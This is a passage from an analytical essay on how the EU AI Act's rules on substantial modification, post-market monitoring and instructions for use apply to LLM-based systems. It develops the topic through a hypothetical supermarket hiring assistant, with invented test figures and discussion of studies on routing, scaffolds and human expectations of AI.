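In principle, a router can make a system better than any of its models. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and collected ten answers from each model to every question. They then estimated the accuracy of an ideal router, which knows each model's true probability of success on each question and always picks the model with the highest:

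accuracy of the ideal router = average over all questions of the highest success probability among the models

The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4% accuracy, and the ideal router reached 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues describe this as a 54% reduction in errors. That figure is the average of 16 percentages, so it gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with few errors left to remove. On one programming test, a fall in the error rate from 2.6% to 0.5% counts as an 80% reduction. If accuracy is averaged over all the benchmarks first, the error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of about 36%.

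The paper's title claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. This figure comes from a more generous set-up, in which all 21 models answer every question ten times and a judge, at no cost, always picks a correct answer if there is one. The answers cost an average of about $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. Fowler and colleagues expect that a more efficient method could reduce the cost, and they say their frontier is not a deployment strategy.

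Choosing the best answer afterwards is much easier than choosing the best model in advance. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but a router that chooses a model before seeing the answers will be right 50% of the time. A judge that sees both answers can get closer to 75% if it can recognise the correct one, for example by running code. The supermarket chain has no such way to check whether an applicant would be good at the job.

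Real routers also lack the ideal router's knowledge of each model's chances of success. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a router that finds a correct answer whenever any model gives one. The researchers attribute this gap to routers learning which models are good in general but not which one will succeed on a particular question. A simple method that chooses the model with the best record on similar questions was among the top two on every benchmark. More training data, larger text encoders and more fine-tuning improved eight of the routers by only 1.24 points on average.

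*LLMRouterBench* (2026) similarly found that the practical gains from routing may be smaller than people assumed. For many questions, only one model had the right answer, and routers frequently failed to choose it. A provider should therefore describe the results of the router it uses, since the results of an ideal router are a poor guide to what a deployer will get.

### Does a scaffold add ability or only move it?

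A sceptic could argue that a scaffold only moves reasoning from one place to another and gives a model no new ability. Qian and colleagues make a similar point when they write that scaffolding "does not replace raw reasoning capability; it reallocates it". In their study, the builder model worked out the structure of the tasks once and stored the result as code, which then did part of the weaker model's work.

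The most extreme run in the study supports the sceptic. In that run, a scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered practically all the questions by fixed rules and scored 87.9%. It would make little sense to credit GPT-5.4-mini with an ability that the system would still have without the model. This suggests testing a system by replacing its model with a much weaker one. If performance hardly changes, the ability is mostly in the scaffold.

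The reply works less well for the ARC-AGI-3 results. The Provider Adapter preserved reasoning that the model had already produced, so the model could build on it. The adapter contained no knowledge of the games and did not solve any part of them. The scaffold therefore revealed a latent capability rather than importing one. A forklift licence register is different again, because it adds information that neither the model nor the firm's programmers had.

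Qian and colleagues also argue that their scaffolds mainly recovered latent competence, because the gains were largest where the weaker model had the most room to improve. This is weak evidence, since a model that scores 98% cannot gain more than two points from any source. The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself are better evidence, because they raised its accuracy by about 19 points without help from a stronger model. However, the sample answers gave it some new information.

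There may often be no clean way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined how Claude Opus 4.6 found its answers on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The model read the answer from a figure in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 31% with another. The paper concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits the routes to a solution and the model determines how well the system uses them.

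Whether an ability belongs to the model or to the scaffold matters much less for oversight than for a theory of machine ability. Article 14 applies to the whole system, including the scaffold and the connections. If the hiring tool can infer an illness and mark the applicant down for it, the applicant is equally disadvantaged whether the inference came from the model or from a rule in the surrounding code. The provider cannot defend omitting the ability by pointing out that the model alone lacks it.

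The source of an ability still matters because it affects how the system fails and what happens when someone changes a part. An ability that depends on fixed rules will probably survive a change of model, while one that depends on the model may not. A faulty rule also tends to cause many errors at once. Qian and colleagues found the largest differences between repeated runs where builders relied on code to solve the tasks, because a single logic error could change benchmark accuracy by tens of points. In the hiring tool, a faulty rule for reading dates could lead to misjudging every applicant who uses a particular format. A recruiter would be more likely to notice that pattern than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

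## When does a new ability make it a different system in law?

A new ability makes a high-risk AI system a new system in law only if the ability comes from a change that counts as a *substantial modification*. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. Discovering an ability that the system already had is not a change, so it falls under the provider's separate duty to monitor the system in use.

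### The definition, element by element

The definition in Article 3(23), as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has four elements:

- There is a change to the AI system.
- It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

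The "system" is the whole product, so changes to parts other than the model count too. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, Daniel Schnurr proposes sorting changes by where they occur. His list includes fine-tuning the model, adding tools or scaffolds, revising the standing instructions, reconfiguring filters, and changing how humans oversee the system.

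A change counts as foreseen only if the provider foresaw it. Even if the supermarket chain always meant to connect the hiring tool to its personnel database, the connection is unforeseen unless the software firm's assessment covered it.

New abilities matter mainly for the fourth element. The requirements include Articles 13 and 14, so a change can affect compliance by making the description of the system wrong. If an update enables the hiring tool to infer illnesses, the instructions for use omit a relevant capability and the recruiter can no longer properly understand the tool. On this reading, any unforeseen change that adds a relevant capability is a substantial modification, at least if the firm does not correct the instructions at the same time. The wording allows this reading, but no authority has confirmed it.

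The Act is also unclear about how certain the effect must be. Article 3(23) applies if compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The article's wording would let the firm test a new version and skip the assessment if nothing relevant had changed. The recital's wording would require a new assessment whenever the firm could not rule out an effect, which is nearly always the case for a new language model.

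### Changes determined in advance

If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider can avoid a second assessment by covering later changes in the first one. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed them. The instructions for use must also list the changes, so the overseer can read about them.

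The exemption covers only systems that keep learning, but Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. The software firm might therefore announce that it will replace its model every year and argue that it foresaw each replacement. This argument is weak, because the firm could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. CERRE notes that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and the same should apply to planned replacements. The firm should therefore have to set a specific limit, such as "accuracy will stay above 85% for every age group", rather than state only that "the model may change".

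### The Blue Guide's test for software

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, which the Commission explains in its *Blue Guide*, last revised in 2022. The guide is not binding, but national authorities rely on it heavily, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). By their account, a software update results in a new product if it meets all three of these conditions:

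- It modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

Whoever makes the modification becomes the manufacturer, and the law firm Cooley (2022) adds that the new manufacturer's name and address must appear on the product. The guide does not require new tests for aspects the modification does not affect. This exemption is less useful for a language model, because a replacement could change the results on any task.

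Nannini and colleagues object that the third condition fits agents badly, since a system that changes during use may never come onto the market again. This is a fair criticism of the Blue Guide, but Article 43(4) largely resolves the problem for high-risk AI by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer continues to use the system.

All these rules depend on a change to the system. But people can discover a latent capability while the parameters, scaffold and connections stay the same.

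### Adaptation, learning and drift

It is harder to say what counts as a change in an agent, because agents adapt during use. *Behavioural drift* is a gradual shift in what a system does without anyone updating it. Nannini and colleagues distinguish drift from two easier cases. The examples in the middle column apply their distinctions to the hiring tool.

| Case | In the hiring tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
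|---|---|---|
| Foreseen adaptation | The tool chooses among the connections listed in its documentation, or looks up a job description | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks |
| Continued learning | The tool adjusts its model's parameters according to whom the recruiters hire | Possibly, if the initial assessment did not cover the learning |
| Emergent drift | Notes from thousands of applications slowly alter the rankings, or the tool combines its connections in a way nobody planned | Hard to determine, because there may be no single moment of change |

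The boundary between learning and drift is less clear in the Act than in this scheme. Nannini and colleagues associate learning mainly with changes to a model's parameters, and treat memory that persists between sessions as a source of drift. But Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include a memory that affects rankings. If so, a provider could bring memory under the exemption by limiting what the memory can change and testing the tool at those limits.

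### A deployer adds a tool

When the supermarket chain connects the hiring tool to its personnel database, the tool needs a new assessment if the software firm did not foresee the connection and the connection affects compliance, for instance by giving the tool access to sickness records. The chain would be responsible for the assessment, because under Article 25 a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The firm would have to help by providing information and reasonable technical access. A connection that the firm had already tested and offered as an option should not require a new assessment.

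CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. He finds the outcome less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its job roles, or only changes the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in the settings the vendor provides.

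The chain's IT department may not realise that its afternoon's work has made the chain a provider. The Act also does not appear to require the chain to tell the software firm about the change, so the firm may keep supplying instructions that no longer fit the tool.

### The supplier updates the model

If the supplier replaces the model behind its interface, the software firm, as the hiring tool's provider, has to decide whether the tool needs a new assessment. CERRE treats a model swap that significantly affects accuracy as an open case, and the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it. The firm also has to know about the swap. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access needed for compliance, and the firm could use that agreement to secure advance notice and time to test.

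It is unsettled whether the supplier could count as the party that modified the tool. That would be strange, since the supplier may not know which products contain its model, but Article 25 does not clearly exclude it. If the firm sends 5% of real applications to the new model as a trial, it is also uncertain whether this counts as development work or as use of a modified system.

The Commission has a clearer threshold for general-purpose models, but it is based on computation rather than abilities. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the threshold for treating a modified model as new is a third of the original training computation. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission expects few modifiers to become model providers. Computation is a poor guide to abilities, since a few training examples can bring out a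 latent ability.

An update to one AI system can affect another that nobody modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation, and another uses the estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under a plan that the system's assessment covered, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. The alarm system may then receive estimates outside the range covered by its validation tests and perform worse.

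### A user finds a new prompt

If a recruiter finds a wording that gets the hiring tool to infer illnesses, the tool doesn't need a new assessment, because she has changed only the input. But once the software firm learns of the ability, it has to respond through *post-market monitoring*. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data from deployers and other sources on their high-risk systems, throughout the systems' lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page shows that the purpose is to evaluate whether the systems continue to comply, and that the analysis must, where relevant, include their interaction with other AI systems. The firm would probably have to correct the instructions for use and might have to block such requests.

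Article 72 thus requires the firm to keep learning about a system after its sale. But use mostly reveals what the system tends to do. If nobody has yet entered a prompt that brings out an ability, the logs will contain no sign of it, and Article 72 may not lead the firm to look for it.

Article 13 covers known or foreseeable risks, so whether the tool ever complied depends on whether a competent provider would have foreseen this one. If so, the original assessment was faulty, and the firm has been selling a non-compliant system. If not, the instructions may have been adequate when the firm wrote them, but they no longer are.

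Discovering an ability can also lead to a change in the system. The chain revises the system's prompt if it saves the recruiter's wording as a standing instruction, and the firm changes a safeguard if it adds a filter to block that wording. Both kinds of change are on Schnurr's list. Requiring a new assessment for a filter that only reduces risk would be perverse, and the Blue Guide's second condition weighs against it. But a filter that also blocks legitimate questions could affect compliance by lowering accuracy.

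### An agent's memory shifts its behaviour

Suppose the hiring tool's stored notes gradually lead it to rank people lower if they have had several short jobs. No new assessment is needed if the software firm foresaw such effects, tested them and set limits that the tool has stayed within.

Otherwise, the answer depends on whether stored notes count as a change to the system. Neither literal answer is attractive, because counting them makes every note a potential substantial modification, while not counting them means they can never trigger an assessment, however much they change the tool's behaviour. A better approach is to judge their combined effect by checking whether the tool still performs within the range that the firm assessed. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check on whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but warns that it would increase the compliance burden.

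As the provider, the firm has to act. But each customer's copy of the tool develops its own memory, so the firm needs data from the chain about what has happened to the chain's copy.

### The Commission's guidance

The Commission has not yet settled these questions. A document on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange information, lists guidelines on substantial modification as under preparation, together with guidelines on post-market monitoring. CERRE still described the guidance as forthcoming in June 2026, and there appears to be no public draft. The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 concern which systems are high-risk, not later changes to those systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

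The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, may indicate how the Commission will interpret substantial modification under the AI Act, since the two laws define the term in much the same way. As CERRE describes it, the assessment under the draft covers whether an update introduces new threats, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Similar guidance for the AI Act would help with model swaps and added tools but not with latent capabilities, because the assessment would again start from an update.

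### Can an agent that drifts comply at all?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently put high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift on the EU market. They argue that if a provider cannot tell when an agent has left the range of behaviour the provider assessed, it cannot meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, or monitor the agent as Article 72 requires.

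The alternative reading is that a provider only has to foresee that the agent will adapt, and then monitor it. The CERRE paper leans towards this reading, recommending that routine changes stay outside the regime, partly because monitoring duties apply anyway. CERRE's members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper's conclusions.

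If the drift is untraceable, Nannini and colleagues have the better argument, because monitoring cannot make up for changes it cannot detect. Suppose the hiring tool shortlisted 30% of applicants over fifty in the original tests, and one month it shortlists 26% of 400 such applicants. If nothing had changed, the monthly figure would fall between about 25.5% and 34.5% in 95% of months, so 26% is within the expected range. If the rate is still 26% after 2,400 applicants, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the expected range is then about 28% to 32%. But the cause could be a different mix of applicants. To find out, the firm has to run its original test applications twice, once with the tool's initial memory and once with its current memory, which is possible only if it saved both.

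Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and comparing the agent's behaviour with the original assessment. They also want providers to have a written procedure for deciding when a deviation meets the definition in Article 3(23).

Their conclusion covers fewer agents than it may seem to. The firm could clear the agent's memory after each application and fix its list of connections, which would make most of the remaining adaptation foreseeable and testable. Not every undetected shift should make an agent unlawful, either. A change in the tone of its emails to applicants may have no bearing on the risks, and Article 14 requires only oversight that is appropriate and proportionate. The conclusion is harder to avoid for agents that need a long memory or work with other agents. Nannini and colleagues say that no one has yet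 published methods for demonstrating conformity despite drift in multi-agent systems.

They were wrong, however, to present this as current law in April 2026, because the high-risk requirements did not apply then and still do not. Recruitment tools sold before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the recitals call for judging such changes by type and model. Notes that accumulate in one customer's copy hardly change the design of a model range. A hiring agent that a supermarket chain buys in November 2027 could therefore keep changing for years without ever coming under Article 14.

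## Can one description cover a general-purpose system?

A description that the provider writes once, before anyone uses the system, can cover the system's stated task fairly well but not every ability that affects risk, because the provider does not know all of them.

Suppose the software firm turns its hiring tool into a recruitment assistant. The assistant still ranks applications for store jobs, but the recruiter also gets a text box to ask anything about the applicants, and the supermarket chain can connect the assistant to other software. The firm now has to write its instructions for use.

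### The argument against a fixed description

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To support oversight, a description has to list what the system can and cannot do.
2. A system built on a general-purpose model has no closed list of tasks.
3. Its abilities depend partly on conditions that the provider does not set, such as the wording of a request or the software that a deployer connects.
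4. Therefore, no description written before use is complete.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes older recruitment programs that rank applicants largely by counting the words a CV shares with the job description and giving some words more weight. A provider could fully explain such a program on one page, and nobody could get it to answer a question about an applicant's health. A language model can extract the facts from a CV, compare them with the job and produce a score, all in response to one prompt. It can also translate the CV, guess the applicant's age or write a rejection letter, and no one can list everything else it can do.

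The large effect of scaffolds on some benchmark scores supports the premise about conditions.

The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it looks, because no product description is complete. The maker of a kitchen knife does not list everything it can cut, and this causes no trouble because people can work out the rest. A critic who argues that fixed descriptions fail overseers must also show that the missing information matters and that overseers cannot work it out themselves. Both are plausible for the recruitment assistant. It may summarise CVs well but miscount years of experience, so the recruiter cannot judge one ability from another as she could with a knife.

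### The defence

A defender can argue that the description need not list everything, because Article 14 requires overseers to understand only the "relevant" capacities and limitations. The provider chooses the system's intended purpose, which limits what is relevant. The provider can also fix the configuration, meaning the model version, the standing instructions and the permitted connections, and then measure how well it does its job.

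The firm can measure the ranking function well. Suppose it takes a random sample of 1,000 past applications and finds that the assistant agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of them. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, and the result should carry over to next year's applications if they resemble the past ones. The firm can generalize this way because it has a population of real applications to sample from.

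It has no such population for the text box, because nobody knows before launch what recruiters will type. The firm could collect questions from a few pilot customers. That would give it a fair sample of common questions, but it would probably miss the unusual ones, which may carry most of the risk.

### Limitations inside the task, abilities outside it

The defence is strongest for limitations inside the stated task, because the task defines what counts as a failure. The firm can find out whether scanned CVs cause problems by running the same applications as scans and as text files and comparing the results. The recruiter can also spot many of these failures herself by reading the CV and seeing that the assistant has missed a qualification.

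Even here, the firm may have too little data. If only 60 of the 1,000 applicants are over fifty, an agreement rate of 85% for that group has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 94%. The firm can narrow this range by testing more applications from people over fifty.

The defence is weakest for abilities outside the task that bear on risk. Article 14(2) also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The intended purpose therefore cannot be the only limit on what is relevant.

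The defender can appeal to the word "foreseeable", but asking a provider to foresee the misuse of an ability it has not discovered seems circular. Starting with what people want from the system avoids this problem. Recital 65 of the Act, which Punzi and colleagues reproduce in their appendix, describes foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour". A recruiter who can type any question might well want to know which applicants are often ill, plan to have children or belong to a trade union. The firm can list such questions before it tests anything, then test whether the assistant answers them.

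This method misses abilities that the assistant uses without being asked. For example, the assistant might infer an illness from an applicant's phrasing and lower his rank, even though no one has misused it. That ability is clearly relevant, because it threatens the applicant's fundamental rights during ordinary use. The firm can look for such effects by submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one clue, but it will find only the effects of clues it thought to test. The word "relevant" shortens the list of abilities a provider must describe, but it does not help the provider find them.

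### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 are about which systems are high-risk. They also matter for descriptions because the Commission interprets "intended purpose" in them and confirms that this purpose is important in assessing compliance with the high-risk requirements.

For general-purpose systems, the Commission considers everything the provider publishes, from technical documentation to advertising. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission says this applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026) presents foreseeability as a requirement, but "in particular" suggests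 that foreseeable uses are only the clearest cases.

A provider cannot exclude a use just by saying so in its terms of service if it promotes that use elsewhere. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The European Commission is more lenient towards systems with a narrow stated purpose. It says in a footnote that software for choosing between business tenders does not become high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of assessing a self-employed person's offer, as long as its use does not in effect select or reject the person instead of the proposal.

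Together, these positions strengthen the defence of fixed descriptions for narrow products and weaken it for broad ones. The defence relies on the intended purpose to limit which capabilities are relevant. For a broadly marketed system, the Commission partly reverses this and uses the capabilities to work out the intended purpose. The provider of an office chatbot advertised for "any task" might then have to describe how well it ranks job applicants, marks exams and scores borrowers. These are three of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas and lists several uses in most of them. The software firm's job is much easier if it states that its assistant is only for ranking applications for store jobs and answering questions about them, and if its advertisements match.

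The chain cannot avoid these rules by having a recruiter check every ranking. The Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use falls in the high-risk category, although it may help show that a system performs only a minor task that qualifies for an exemption.

The draft also covers systems made of several parts, including agents that work together. The Commission would assess the parts as one system if they jointly influence a decision about a person and together serve an intended high-risk purpose. In one of the draft's examples, a tool checks professional accreditations against official registers and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". It is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A separate tool for checking forklift licences would probably be exempt too. But if the recruitment assistant uses the result to rank applicants, the check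 becomes part of a high-risk system, and the firm has to describe and test the combination.

This rule prevents providers from splitting a product into parts that look harmless. It is less useful for combinations that nobody intended. If the chain connects the assistant to an agent that plans shifts, and sickness records reach the ranking by accident, the two agents serve no intended purpose together. The assistant is still high-risk, but the draft does not explain how the firm could have described this effect in advance.

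The guidelines do not appear to be final yet. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation was extended by a month to 23 July, and the European Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission's overview of the Act did not list them in September. The final guidelines won't be binding either, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them.

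### When the deployer has to write the description

Suppose the supermarket chain uses its general office chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying the recruitment assistant. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" so that the system becomes high-risk. The provision explicitly includes general-purpose systems. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that building an agent to sift CVs can have the same result.

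As the new provider, the chain would have to assess the risks, compile technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment, and register the system in an EU database. It would also have to write the instructions its own recruiters read. Data Protection Report warns that compiling the documentation is harder once development is complete, and in this case another company developed the system.

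Who has to write the description depends largely on how the chatbot's vendor presents the product:

| The vendor's materials | Likely position under the draft guidelines | Who describes the system for recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise the chatbot for hiring | It is high-risk from the start | The vendor |
| Exclude hiring clearly and everywhere | It is not high-risk until the chain uses it to rank applicants | The chain |
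| Exclude hiring in the terms of service but promote it in advertisements | It is high-risk, although the vendor may not have classified it that way | Probably the vendor, but the chain may be caught too |

The last case is uncertain because Article 25(1)(c) does not specify whose classification counts. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to include examples.

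If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring, that exclusion keeps it out of the high-risk rules but can also leave the chain without documentation. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help the new one, unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The chain could still test the chatbot on 1,000 old applications, but it may be unable to keep the model version from changing or read the vendor's standing instructions, so it would struggle to say which configuration it had tested.

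Article 25(1)(c) is sensible in one respect, since the chain knows best what it will use the chatbot for. But the provision only moves the duty to describe the system to the chain, which probably knows less about the model's abilities than anyone else involved.

It is also unclear how much use is needed to change a system's intended purpose. A permanent ranking process would surely be enough. One recruiter who pastes two CVs into the chatbot against company policy is a harder case.

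### What the model's supplier has to tell the firm

The software firm is better placed than the chain in that example because it builds its assistant directly on a general-purpose model. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's supplier to give information and documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. According to Recital 101, these companies need a "good understanding" of the model and its capabilities.

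Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content, which Punzi and colleagues describe as high-level information on the model, how the supplier developed it, and where the data came from. Annex XII does not list test results. Annex XI requires more detailed documentation, including the training process and the main design choices, but this goes only to the Commission's AI Office and to national authorities on request. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself, so an authority may know more about the model inside the recruitment assistant than the firm that has to describe the assistant.

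The supplier may also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. A voluntary code of practice offers a standard documentation form, but Punzi and colleagues conclude that it largely follows the two annexes and does not close the information gap. The firm can ask for more information in its contract with the supplier. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms but, according to the study, has not yet published any.

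None of this covers abilities that nobody has tested. The supplier has no results to pass on, and it has never seen the assistant's prompts, connections or users. "Good understanding" could reasonably mean that the supplier has to explain what it tested and what it left out. That would help the firm concentrate on the gaps, but the minimum list does not clearly require it.

Knowledge of a risk may also be split between the companies. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should fall partly on whoever can reasonably foresee a harm. Model suppliers can foresee general risks such as disinformation, while companies further down the chain know the context of use. The supplier may know that its model is good at guessing personal traits from text, and a hiring firm knows what applicants write about themselves, but both may fail to connect these facts and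 foresee that the model could infer an illness from a job application.

Teichmann notes that the Act may relax some documentation duties for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. But a firm that uses an open model can examine it directly, keep the same version for years, and fine-tune it to search for hidden abilities. This access is probably more useful than the documentation for describing an unusual ability.

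### Drafting the instructions for use

Punzi and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to collecting evidence for a system like the recruitment assistant. The team, which included researchers in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions cover topics such as the format of CVs, the languages the system supports, the features it treats as signs of good performance, and what happens if another company's model changes. The study contains no performance tests, and the team has not yet evaluated the toolkit with users.

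The table below gives some draft entries for the assistant. The figures are invented, but most of the tests are of kinds the study suggests. "Tested" means the firm can check the statement by measurement before the sale. "Bounded" means the firm can set a limit for the conditions it tried but cannot rule out worse results in others. "Not known" means the firm has no adequate evidence.

| Draft entry | Status | Basis |
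|---|---|---|
| The assistant ranks applications for store jobs in German or French and answers questions about them. | The firm's decision | Intended purpose |
| It agrees with experienced recruiters on 85% of applications, give or take 2 points. | Tested | 1,000 past applications, with one fixed model version |
| For applicants over fifty, the figure is between 76% and 94%. | Tested, but imprecise | 60 of those applications |
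| Agreement falls to 78% for scanned CVs. | Tested | The same applications as scans |
| A two-year career break lowers the score by 4 points out of 100 on average. | Tested | Pairs of applications that differ only in the break |
| Deleting the passages that the assistant highlights changes the score in 70% of cases. | Tested | Repeated scoring with passages removed |
| Clues to five named illnesses change the average score by less than 1 point. | Bounded | Paired applications; other illnesses or clues may have larger effects |
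| The assistant refused every direct question about an applicant's health. | Bounded | 50 wordings, each tried on 60 applications |
| Other personal traits that the assistant can infer from an applicant's writing | Not known | No complete list of traits to test |
| What the assistant can do when connected to software outside the tested list | Not known | The firm cannot test connections it has not seen |
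| Whether the model's training data included biased hiring decisions | Not known to the firm | The supplier has not disclosed it |

Most entries marked "tested" concern how well the assistant ranks applications, while most marked "not known" concern abilities the firm never asked for.

The entry on health questions is easy to overstate. The firm made 3,000 attempts without getting an answer, but they covered only 50 wordings, so it has only 50 trials for judging how the assistant would handle new ones. By the rule of thumb for repeated failures, up to about 6% of similar wordings could still work. The instructions should therefore say that the assistant "refused all 50 wordings we tried", not that it "cannot discuss health".

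The entry on highlighted passages is also limited, because the test shows that the passages affect the score but not that they are the main reason for it. The firm cannot examine a closed model's internal calculation. For open models, Punzi and colleagues list additional techniques, such as tracing a score back to parts of the model's numerical representation of the text.

The firm needs a different response to each of the three unknowns. It could ask the supplier about the training data and block connections that it has not tested. It has no comparable remedy for the traits the assistant can infer, but it can keep adding new traits to its paired tests.

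Article 13 does not clearly require a provider to list what it does not know, but the firm should include the most serious gaps in the instructions. If the instructions do not mention health, the recruiter may assume that the assistant cannot infer an illness, when the firm has checked only five illnesses. The list has to be short, because the instructions must be concise and nobody can oversee applications while reading the answers to 488 questions. Most of the evidence belongs in the technical documentation.

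The firm can also make the description more complete by narrowing the product. If it replaces the text box with a menu of 12 fixed questions, it can test every question on a large sample of applications, and the recruiter can no longer try a new wording. She loses some convenience, and the chain may prefer a competitor's product that answers any question. The menu would not change the ranking function, so the assistant could still mark an applicant down for an illness that the firm never thought to include in its tests.

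## Do people form correct expectations from what they are told about a system?

People often form wrong expectations of a system, even when what they have been told is accurate. Article 14(4)(a) is about what a person understands, so accurate instructions for use are necessary but not sufficient. The recruiter reads them and fills the gaps by inferring what else the recruitment assistant can do from what she has seen it do well or badly. This kind of inference works fairly well with colleagues, but much less well with language models.

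### Judging a system like a colleague

A person who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people expect the same of AI, and call this "human projection". People who do this take failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability. This reasoning is sound only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system.

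To test this, the two economists collected 414 school mathematics problems and measured how many people got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on harder problems. Their expectations fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong. Among the 222 participants who predicted another person's answers, the fall was about 6.5 points, so people projected onto the AI, but less than they did onto another person.

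In a second experiment, participants delegated 60 tasks one by one to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more tasks of each kind. The success rates that Dreyfuss and Raux had set up imply these results:

| Final choice | Expected successes, ten easy tasks | Expected successes, ten hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
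| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans for easy tasks, AI for hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. A provider could apply this finding at almost no cost by not giving the recruitment assistant a first name.

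Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a usually accurate parenting chatbot. Some parents saw the kind of misunderstanding a person might have, and others saw bizarre answers. Of those who saw the bizarre answers, 39% later asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

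### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from a language model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

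For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would change it, and focused on the likely ones. BERT predicted that a wrong answer changes people's estimates more often than a correct one (46% of the time versus 32%).

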